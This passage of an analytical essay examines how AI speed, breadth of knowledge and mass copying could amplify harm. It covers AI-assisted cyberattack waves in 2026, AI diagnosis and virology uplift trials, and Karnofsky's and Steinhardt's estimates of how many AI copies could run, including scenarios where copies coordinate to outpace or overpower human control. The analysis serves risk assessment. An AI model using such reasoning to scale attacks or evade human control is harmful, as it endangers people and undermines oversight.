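If 20% of a task is waiting, and an AI does the rest 100 times faster than a person, the overall speedup is S = 1/(0.2 + 0.8/100) = 1/0.208, or about 4.8. If the task took a person 100 hours, the AI would need 20.8, and would spend 20 of them waiting. Even an infinitely fast AI would need those 20 hours, so no AI could do the task more than five times faster than a person.

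| Share of the original time spent waiting | Overall speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | If the rest is 100 times faster | If the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The value of a very fast AI depends mostly on how much of the job is waiting. Finding a flaw in a program the attacker has already downloaded involves almost no waiting, while fraud that needs a bank to process a transfer involves a lot. The Russian group relied partly on deceptive emails, which do nothing until someone opens them, and on tampering with hotel Wi-Fi, which works only when the right guest connects.

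Human review also slows an attack. Suppose that in Anthropic's example of a break-in, the AI worked for four hours and a person reviewed its findings for ten minutes. An AI 100 times faster would finish its part in 2.4 minutes, but the review would still take ten. The whole job would be only about 20 times faster, and the review would take up four-fifths of the remaining time. The operators could skip the review, but they would then risk acting on passwords and discoveries that weren't real. A more reliable model would need less checking, so it would make attacks faster even if it produced text no faster.

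Waiting limits how soon one attack can finish, but not how many can run at once. Someone who sends a deceptive email to a thousand offices will probably get a first response sooner than someone who sends it to one. The agents in the 2025 campaign worked on several targets in parallel, so a delay at one did not hold up the others.

### Could events outrun human reaction?

A broader argument is that AI could make events move too fast for people to control. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to stopping a car. Even perfect brakes are useless until the driver reacts, and at 100 kilometres an hour a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 42 metres first. People likewise need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response that is better than a random one. According to the argument, if AI speeds events up enough,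 people will play almost no part in them, and a future that people do not control will probably be bad.

AI Impacts lists several replies. AI will probably speed up the detection of dangers as well as the dangers themselves. It is unclear how much civilisation's survival so far has depended on anyone steering it. Human extinction would also be so unusual that predicting it takes stronger evidence than predicting a smaller catastrophe.

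In 2003, the Slammer worm spread faster than people could respond, but it had no payload, so they could clean up afterwards. A slow response is disastrous only if the damage is hard to undo by the time people act, as it was for the Ukrainian firms whose files NotPetya wiped.

Defenders may also have less time to react to attacks that used to need a skilled person at every step. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports an October 2026 demonstration of ARTEX, an AI hacking agent that a Chinese developer had released to the public. S&J, a security company in Tokyo, gave it three lines of instructions in Japanese. ARTEX took about three minutes to complete a simulated attack and retrieve email addresses and passwords. Real targets may well take longer, but few organisations could meet to agree on a response in three minutes. Experts quoted in the article say slow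 decisions inside Japanese organisations let damage spread.

Defenders can automate their reactions too. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, advises organisations to let software cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines at once, and to have staff review the incident afterwards. People still set the rules, but the software acts without them in the first few minutes.

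Using AI for defence also carries risks. A false alarm can lock a hospital's own doctors out, whereas an attacker loses almost nothing from a failed attempt. That may be part of why Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. In principle, AI speeds up both sides, but not necessarily equally or at the same time.

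### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that Britain could see an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were already finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them.

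Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC did report that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software meant for testing an organisation's own security with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, and said that the tools gave them "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. But the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned at once from failures and cost little to run in large numbers. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

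The NCSC added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is only limited comfort, because patches would also have stopped much of the earlier worms' spread, but many owners had not installed them. The finding also describes the tools that ordinary attackers were using that autumn, and may not hold for long. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December, warns that progress in the most advanced models has changed the risk for every organisation.

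Japan has the most detailed numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the commission's preliminary count of 2,094 incidents between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. There were fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts September's total at 303. In the first 16 days of October, companies filed 830 reports, about 52 a day, five times September's rate.

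It is hard to say how much of this increase AI caused. Nippon.com says only that people think many of the attackers used AI. Researchers at a subsidiary of GMO Internet Group, a Japanese technology company, found signs that attackers may have used ARTEX against about 80 Japanese companies. If each of those companies filed one report in early October, they would account for roughly a tenth of the 830. Attackers may also have used other AI tools in other attacks.

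The number of reports also overstates the number of separate attacks, because one break-in at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. The figure of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once. But the commission's data leave out financial and telecommunications firms. Some of the rise may also come from attacks that would once have hit other countries. John Hultquist, who leads a team of threat analysts at Google, said the number of attacks in the United States had levelled off. Attackers seemed to be looking for targets elsewhere, and AI helps them work in languages they do not speak.

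The FBI's notice of 5 December describes AI-enabled campaigns that have targeted organisations around the world since at least October, in several critical infrastructure sectors including government and law enforcement. The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" in the notice because an executive order from the Trump administration requires that term, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI did not identify the attackers or say which agencies they had targeted. The notice is good evidence that the attacks are widespread and fast, but it does not measure the harm they have done.

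### More attacks of familiar kinds

All this fits well with one half of the argument from the interface. People tested stolen passwords, looked for badly configured systems and copied databases long before they had AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient and to let them work on a larger scale, but not to change their basic goals.

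The argument also holds only if the number of attacks stays roughly the same, and the evidence is against that. Many weak systems used to be safe because nobody had time to examine them. The NCSC warns that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. The FBI says that AI-enabled attacks rapidly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. A skilled person could combine the same mistakes, but would seldom spend a week looking for them at a small firm of no particular interest.

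A catastrophe has to be a single event, so hundreds of separate thefts do not qualify. A break-in at a company that many others depend on could come much closer. NotPetya, for example, started from widely used accounting software. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports a survey that counted 52 breaches at shared business services in November 2026, up from fewer than ten a month until that summer. One, at the customer-data service KARTE, affected about 2,200 companies.

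Nobody has publicly tied the KARTE attack to an AI, and the reported harm was leaked data, not destroyed data. But an intruder with full administrative control of such a service could often delete its customers' data as easily as copy it. The harm would depend mainly on what the intruder wanted and whether the customers had backups the intruder couldn't reach.

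## Breadth of knowledge: medical diagnosis and laboratory biology

An AI's advantage over a person with a search engine is that it has the facts at hand all at once. It has little advantage in access to them, because language models learned most of what they know from text that people can also read. An intruder who has never seen a hospital's backup software, for example, can look up the manual. But a person must suspect that something matters before looking it up, and must then find it and understand it, which can take years in an unfamiliar field.

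Breadth of knowledge matters most when a problem needs facts from two fields. If written knowledge were divided into 100 fields, there would be 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2). Someone who has mastered three fields covers three of those pairs. A hundred specialists, one per field, know all the facts between them, but none covers a pair alone, so they have to work out whom to talk to. A model that has read everything covers every pair in principle. Most pairs are surely useless, though, and a model that has stored two facts may still fail to connect them.

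### How much a model can store

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no grammar or pattern, so a model can predict them only by remembering them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × log₂(2,048) = 704 bits. For N strings,

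bits memorised = 704 × N − bits still needed to write out the strings with the model's help

As the researchers added strings, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. They took the highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25.1 million bits, the content of some 35,700 strings. On average, the models memorised 3.51 bits per parameter, or 3.83 when each parameter was stored with twice as many digits, and the figure usually quoted is 3.6.

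That figure depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with invented facts that found about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a later experiment modelled on that of Morris and colleagues.

The usual estimate for people comes from a 1986 paper by Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains how Landauer got it. In the experiments Landauer analysed, people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes to days later. Comparing their scores with those of people who had not seen the material showed how much was memory and how much was guessing. Whatever the material, people retained about two bits for each second of study. If someone kept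 this up for 16 waking hours a day over 70 years, the total would be

2 × 3,600 × 16 × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9 billion bits

or about 370 megabytes. This fits Merkle's summary of a little over a billion bits. The table divides the capacity of two models by this figure. One is GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and the other is an invented model with a trillion.

| Bits stored per parameter | GPT-3, in human lifetimes of learning | Trillion-parameter model, in human lifetimes of learning |
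|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 50 | about 270 |
| 2 | about 120 | about 680 |
| 3.6 | about 210 | about 1,200 |

These ratios are very rough. Landauer's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, and it assumes that people never forget anything they still remembered when tested. The models that memorised random strings had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the result to GPT-3 means extrapolating to a model almost 9,000 times larger.

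The comparison is also uneven, because it sets the most a model could hold against what a person actually retains. It might be fairer to compare the model's capacity with that of the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Merkle cites estimates of 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, each possibly holding a few bits. By that measure, the brain would hold more than even the trillion-parameter model. Landauer also left out physical skills, such as riding a bicycle.

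A model also does not fill its capacity with useful facts. Meta trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store one bit for every 520 tokens of training data. Morris and colleagues found that once a model reaches its capacity, it memorises less about individual texts and learns more general patterns. It will probably still retain a fact that appears in thousands of documents, but may not retain one that appears only in a single laboratory's notes.

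The arithmetic makes it plausible that a large model remembers far more written material than any person, but contests between models and people are better evidence of whether remembering more helps.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

On 22 October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of such a contest. Microsoft's researchers had general physicians and an AI system called MAI-DxO diagnose simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. The physicians could consult textbooks and the internet, according to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

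The hard cases were 304 medical puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the simulation worked. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman had a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics had not helped. The player could then type questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second AI with the full case file answered only what the player asked.

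Players often ordered tests that the published case did not mention. At first the second AI replied that the result was not available, but this revealed that the player was on the wrong track, so the researchers had it invent results that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possibly problematic, and found none that gave away the diagnosis. A third AI graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counted as correct because the treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. Its grades mostly agreed with physicians' own.

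In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly and the physicians 36%. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) also reports a test on more typical cases from an emergency department, where the system got 80% right and the physicians 47%. The system's lead was 47 percentage points on the hard, unusual cases and 33 on the more typical ones. We would expect this if breadth of knowledge helps most with problems that doctors seldom see, though the two sets of cases may differ in other ways.

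This is strong evidence against the ceiling in the argument from the interface, because a physician could have typed every question and test order that the AI typed. The AI's diagnoses also cost less than the physicians', so it didn't do better simply by ordering every test it could.

Looking things up seems to have helped the physicians, but they still scored 47 percentage points below the AI. In the 2025 version, the physicians had to work without textbooks or search engines, and got 20% right. If the two groups of physicians were otherwise alike, reference materials added 16 points.

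One case suggests why. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, describes a patient who had been falling over for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on the nerves, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague, multi-factor explanation. MAI-DxO found that the patient had once had a stomach bypass and ate little fruit. It flagged scurvy as a possible cause, and a vitamin C test confirmed it. Anyone can look up the symptoms of scurvy, but few doctors today would think of it when a patient keeps falling over.

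Scurvy must also have appeared many times in GPT-5's training data, so having the fact in memory was not enough. MAI-DxO has a single model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the favourite diagnosis, one watches costs, and one checks the others' work. Arguing against the favourite diagnosis makes the system try to explain anything that diagnosis leaves out, such as the bleeding gums. Still, most of the ability comes from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 got 78.6% of cases right by itself, and between 79.9% and 85.5% as part of MAI-DxO, depending on how much the system could spend on tests.

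Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study, published in *Science* in April 2026 by researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital. The study also found that an AI diagnosed patients better than doctors did. In the article's example, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs began to get worse, and the doctors thought the medicine had stopped working. The AI correctly suspected that the cause was the patient's history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart.

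Microsoft's study has a large gap because it tested neither specialists nor teams from several departments, to whom hospitals normally send such difficult cases (IT之家, *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, 2026). A generalist, a neurologist and a dentist might well have diagnosed the scurvy together. The study shows that an AI can have more usable breadth than one well-equipped professional, but the human baseline also includes small teams.

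Some of the AI's success could also come from memorized answers, since the journal had already published these cases and the models' training data might have included them. In the 2025 version, the researchers set aside the 56 newest cases, many of which were published after the training data ended. This safeguard weakens with each new generation of models, because their training data could include more of those cases.

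The simulation also left out the physical part of medicine. Someone had already examined the patient and written down signs such as a swollen abdomen or a frightened look. An AI limited to a computer would need that kind of help in a real clinic.

### Written tests in virology

In biology, too, the AI needs someone else to do the physical work, because a person at a computer cannot grow a virus. To cause harm this way, the AI would have to instruct someone who can grow one, or deceive them into helping. The important measure is uplift, which is how much better a person in a laboratory does with an AI's advice than with the internet.

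Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) compared AI models with expert virologists on the *Virology Capabilities Test*. Dozens of virologists with doctorates helped to write its 322 questions, which combine text and images and cover practical problems in laboratory work. The experts, who could use the internet, got an average of 22.1% right on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, which also did very well at diagnosis, got 43.8% right and beat 94% of the experts.

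The experts' low score makes the result harder to interpret. Specialists with internet access missed nearly four in five questions in their own areas, so some questions may depend on details that only a few laboratories know, or on which good virologists disagree. And o3 still got more than half of the questions wrong. But it beat people who had years of practice and internet access, and it did so across the whole test, while each expert answered only questions on familiar topics.

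The test is meant to cover tacit knowledge, or practical know-how. Experts can evidently put some of this into words when asked the right question. Once they do, a model can learn it or work it out from related facts. Such a test cannot measure whether a person can act on the answer.

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had to decide before anyone knew whether the models would help, and failing to rule this out is a much weaker finding than showing it. The direct way to find out is to randomly assign novices to work with or without an AI.

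### Trials with novices

Two such trials, both from 2026, had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of tasks that were relevant to biosecurity and could be done entirely on a computer. Some allowed up to 13 hours. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the others (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

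Experts who had only the internet also took four of the eight sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three of those. On many tasks the AI models did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have. The models' safeguards seem to have been weak, since 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

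*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, tested the same question in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together stand in for the work of building a virus. They were again randomly assigned to have access to AI models or only to the internet. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a favorable measure afterwards.

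Just four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the central sequence of tasks. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. A gap that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time if AI had no effect, so it is suggestive at best.

The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical one. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it. The researchers also found that people with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps, even when they did not finish.

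This trial does not rule out that AI helps. Only nine of the 153 people completed the whole sequence, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. A six-point improvement would nearly double the completion rate.

The two trials used different tasks and measures, so 4.16 and 1.4 cannot be compared directly. The contrast is still informative because a novice answering a question on a screen needs only a correct answer, whereas a novice in a laboratory must also carry out the instructions. Even with correct instructions, the novice may handle the material badly, fail to notice that something looks wrong, or leave out the important part when describing the problem to the AI.

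Both results come from novices using the models of their time, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. A better model might prompt the user for a photograph, identify the mistake and explain how to avoid it. We can't infer much from either result about trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and may lack only knowledge from a neighbouring field. An AI's breadth could matter more to them than to beginners, and a group that wanted to do serious harm would presumably try to recruit a trained biologist.

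### Lee's argument about knowledge

The laboratory trial fits an argument Timothy B. Lee made in late 2023 in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Chess programs kept improving long after they surpassed every human player, because the rules of chess are complete and a faster computer can examine more moves. But Lee argues that knowledge limits most important work at least as much as computing power does.

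Lee imagined a physics student who reaches the edge of what physicists know after reading 20 textbooks. Reading 200 would not give her a superhuman grasp of physics, because the other 180 mostly repeat the first 20. Lee expected AI systems to level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason.

Going beyond that edge takes trial and error, which is slow and usually needs other people's help. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good filament for the light bulb. Much existing knowledge is also scattered and private. Lee takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because no office could gather all of that knowledge.

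Lee concludes that no single AI will master everything. In Lee's view, rocket companies will have the best AI for rockets, chip companies will have the best AI for chips, and armies will not share what they know about weapons with a rogue AI.

The textbook example holds only within one field. The student would learn little from 180 more physics books, but a great deal from 180 books on chemistry, medicine and computer networks. Nobody has time to study all of those in depth, but a model can. Knowledge of one field can also help with a problem in another, as knowledge of stomach surgery helped to explain bleeding gums. Lee anticipates this objection and answers that knowing French literature does not help anyone to design a rocket, which is true but does not apply to every pair of fields.

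The diagnosis results also count against Lee's prediction that performance would level off. The models that did best in Microsoft's tests were general-purpose ones from OpenAI, and they far outperformed general physicians who had access to the same literature.

Lee put the point about trial and error to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who answered that a more intelligent designer could avoid some of it by choosing a design that works even if some measurements are slightly off, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. Lee doubted that this would remove most of the work, and the history of engineering supports that doubt. But Bostrom's answer is stronger for harm than for invention, because someone who wants to do damage, unlike someone who has to make a particular machine work, can drop any plan that needs rare manual skill and pick another.

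One reader replied to Lee that programs had already learned by trial and error to play StarCraft better than almost anyone. StarCraft is a computer war game in which each side sees only part of the map, so this is a good answer to the claim that computers succeed only at games like chess, where nothing is hidden. But those programs could practise against copies of themselves, and no simulator is accurate enough to let an AI practise laboratory work or running a company in the same way.

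Private knowledge is less secure than it would have to be for Lee's argument to hold. The hackers in Anthropic's reports copied whole databases and had AI agents sort them, and EternalBlue leaked even though the NSA meant to keep it secret. Written secrets are therefore only as safe as the computers that store them. Unwritten know-how is harder to steal, though an AI could still try to hire someone who has it.

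### Where trial and error is cheap

Tacit knowledge is a weak barrier where an AI can quickly check on a computer whether an attempt has worked. A programmer's feel for why a program crashes is tacit too, but an AI can run the program thousands of times and learn the same lessons from the results. This helps to explain why models became good at writing exploits so soon after they became good at finding flaws. Breadth is also useful in hacking, because one intrusion may involve an old programming language, a cloud provider's settings and the way an accounts department approves payments, and one person seldom knows all three well.

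Growing cells takes days, and the AI learns the outcome only if someone checks it and reports it accurately. Each failed attempt uses up materials and tries the patience of the person doing the work. A thousand copies of the AI could each suggest a different change to the method, but a novice working alone could not try them all.

This barrier would weaken if laboratories automated more of their work, because an AI like Amodei's could operate the machines. A robot that performs a step the same way every time removes the need for manual skill in that step, and it can send its measurements directly to the AI. As machines take over more steps, laboratory biology becomes more like programming, where an AI can learn from its own mistakes.

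## Two calculations of how many copies could run

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model has the hardware to run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky in 2022 and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in 2023 each used this to estimate how many. Both had to make guesses about future hardware and models, and we can now check some of them.

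### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Both estimates measure computing in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes takes its figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as one guide to how much computing a human-level AI would need. Karnofsky supposed that the first human-level AI would appear around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 operations, and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second. The computing spent on training could therefore run one copy for

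10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 317 million years. Equivalently, it could run some 300 million copies for a year each.

That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the number in the American armed forces, including reserves. It is also 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about five billion.

Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With the central estimate, the computing power used for the same training run would support only about 32 million copies. But Karnofsky says that using Cotra's central figures for every input would give more copies, though human-level AI would arrive later.

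Even 300 million skilled workers are far fewer than eight billion people. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to run more copies on the same machines. He compares the copies to a planet of skilled people who attack us through the internet. This comparison depends on the growth, because that planet's population rivals ours. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that software is harmless because it has no body, since most of us would still worry about these people even though they could not touch anything on Earth.

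The comparison overstates the AIs' strength in that people on another planet would have their own power stations, whereas the AIs would run in buildings that we own and supply with electricity. But it also leaves out an advantage. Karnofsky expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy, perhaps in charge of robots and weapons, so the AIs would start with access that no outsider has.

### Steinhardt's human-equivalent years

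Steinhardt started from how fast people think. He used a published estimate of 380 words a minute, which is also close to the speed at which people read. At 1.33 tokens a word, that makes about 500 tokens a minute, and someone who never stopped thinking would get through

500 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 263 million tokens a year

A language model produces each token with one forward pass, which is one run of its calculations. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations and a forward pass takes 3.5 × 10^11, so the training used as much computing as about 9 × 10^11 forward passes. A model thinking at human speed would make 263 million passes a year, so GPT-3's developer could have used the same amount of computing to run about 3,400 copies at that speed for a year.

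A simpler calculation gives the same result. For each token in training, a model makes a forward pass and then adjusts its parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on one token therefore takes about as much computation as writing three. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the computation used to train it could write about 3 × 300 billion, or 9 × 10^11, tokens. This number is higher for models trained on more text. For the Meta model that trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives about 171,000 human-equivalent years, 50 times GPT-3's figure.

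For 2030, Steinhardt forecast a model trained with 10^28 operations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. Under the scaling rule he used, a developer with more computing should enlarge the model and its training text equally, so each grows with the square root of the computing. The square root of 33,000 is about 180. GPT-3 was also four times larger than was ideal for the computing spent on it, and correcting this adds another factor of four:

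3,400 × 180 × 4 ≈ 2.4 million years

Steinhardt expected good text to run short, so he lowered the 180 to about 100. That would give 1.4 million, but his published forecast is 1.8 million. The difference is small compared with his range of 400,000 to 10 million.

Each of these years is 8,760 hours of thinking, with no sleep or weekends. Someone with a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year, so Steinhardt's 1.8 million years equal about 7.9 million working years. He expected the 2030 model to think five times as fast as a person. At that speed, 1.8 million copies would finish in 2.4 months. Doing the same amount of thinking in that time would take about 40 million people working normal hours, which is more than the world's around 30 million software engineers.

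Karnofsky's total is about 176 times Steinhardt's, mostly because he assumed 100 times as much computing for training. The two agree fairly well on how much computing it takes to run a copy. Steinhardt's forecast implies about 1.8 × 10^14 operations a second, less than twice Karnofsky's figure. But Karnofsky set his figure separately from the size of the training run, while in Steinhardt's method a bigger training run produces a bigger model that takes more computing to run. Steinhardt therefore thought that 10^30 operations would support closer to 18 million copies.

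### Faster copies and shared learning

An owner can make each copy faster by spreading it over more chips, but the chips then work less efficiently. By Steinhardt's rule, making every copy k² times faster divides the total output by k, so one fast copy replaces k³ slower ones. With k = 5, 1.8 million copies at five times human speed become 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed. In 2.4 months, the slower copies would do 1.8 million years of thinking and the faster ones 360,000. (Steinhardt wrote that the faster copies could do this in three days, but by his own rule that would take 25 times as many chips.)

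Giving up four-fifths of the work makes sense for an attacker who must finish before the victim reacts, or whose work consists of steps that each depend on the last. Someone searching a million websites for stolen passwords would do better with the slower copies.

Copies can also pool what they learn. A company can collect the changes that experience would make to each copy's parameters, average them and apply the result to every copy. Steinhardt thought that at least a million copies could learn this way at human speed. Together they would do a million days of learning each day, which is about 2,700 years and which he rounded down to 2,500. He suggested, for example, that a model talking to a million people at once could get more practice at manipulation in an hour than a con artist gets in a lifetime.

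That calculation counts hours of experience, but some hours are more useful than others. A model learns very little from the ten-thousandth request for help with the same spreadsheet. The company would also have to keep training the model on its conversations for it to learn from them. Copies can share a discovery more simply by writing it down for the others to read, as the agents in the 2025 espionage campaign did with their notes.

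### Checking the estimates against 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI's hardware could do. According to its paper *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which could together perform around 10^25 operations a day. From the hardware and the number of messages people sent, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, wrote about 19 trillion tokens a day.

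On that hardware, Karnofsky's training run of 10^30 operations would have taken 274 years. But OpenAI's spending on computing had roughly doubled in the previous year. If the hardware doubled every year until 2036, the same training run would take about seven weeks. Karnofsky's figure is therefore achievable if growth continues for another decade, though Epoch AI does not assume that it will.

At 500 tokens a minute, 19 trillion tokens a day equals the thinking of 26 million people working around the clock, or 80 million working eight hours a day. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is as useful as a token of human thought. Epoch AI tested that assumption on software tasks from the AI evaluator METR. For tasks that take a person an hour, or about 30,000 tokens of human thought, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. By this measure, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2.4 million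 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of seven million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

The same figures provide a check on Karnofsky's estimate of the computation needed to run each copy. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so an hour of human work took between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations, or 3 trillion to 170 trillion per second. Karnofsky's figure of 100 trillion per second is towards the high end of that range, so it does not favor his argument, at least for tasks that GPT-5 could do.

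Use has grown quickly since then. Customers who connected their own programs directly to Google's models used 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, according to Google's *Alphabet earnings Q3 2025* (2025). They were using more than 16 billion a minute by the time of Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), and nearly 32 billion in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The table converts these and other figures into the equivalent number of people thinking without stopping.

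| Model or service | Basis of the estimate | Equivalent number of people thinking non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Steinhardt: training computing, spread over a year | 3,400 |
| A model in 2030 | Steinhardt: training computing, spread over a year | 1.8 million |
| OpenAI's models, October 2025 | 19 trillion tokens a day | 26 million |
| Google's direct customers, October 2026 | 32 billion tokens a minute | 64 million |
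| A human-level AI in 2036 | Karnofsky: training computing, spread over a year | about 300 million |

By this crude measure, one company's traffic passed Steinhardt's 2030 forecast years early. But the comparison favors today's models. Google counts the tokens its models process, which probably include the documents and instructions that customers send, and a model needs far less computation to read a token than to write one. The traffic also comes from many customers with different aims, whereas the copies Karnofsky describes all work together.

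AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. The forecast depends on large gains in efficiency and on superintelligence arriving by then.

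Copies may be scarcer when a new ability first appears. Models now solve harder problems partly by thinking for longer, which uses more tokens per task. The first model to match the best human experts might need so many tokens per task that its owner could run far fewer copies than either calculation implies. Later versions would presumably be cheaper to run.

It is harder to measure how fast models complete whole tasks than how fast they write. When Steinhardt tested GPT-4 in April 2023, it wrote about 370 words a minute, almost exactly his estimate of human thinking speed. But an agent also has to wait for programs to respond and check the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and scored 72.6%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

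### Work that does not divide

Many copies help most when each can work alone. If an attacker wants to look for flaws in 10,000 programs, each of 10,000 copies can take one. Copies can also all try the same problem. If each has a chance p of solving it and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy independently has a probability p = 1% of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one copy finds it is 63% with 100 copies and 99% with 500. But copies of the same model share blind spots, so if the model cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw, p is zero for every copy.

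When one copy's work depends on another's, the copies must coordinate. If a million copies each write a daily report of 500 tokens, a person reading 500 tokens a minute would need almost two years to read one day's reports. Managers can summarise the reports, but if each manager oversees ten others, a million workers need about 111,000 managers in six layers. The summaries leave things out, and an error near the top can misdirect a hundred thousand copies.

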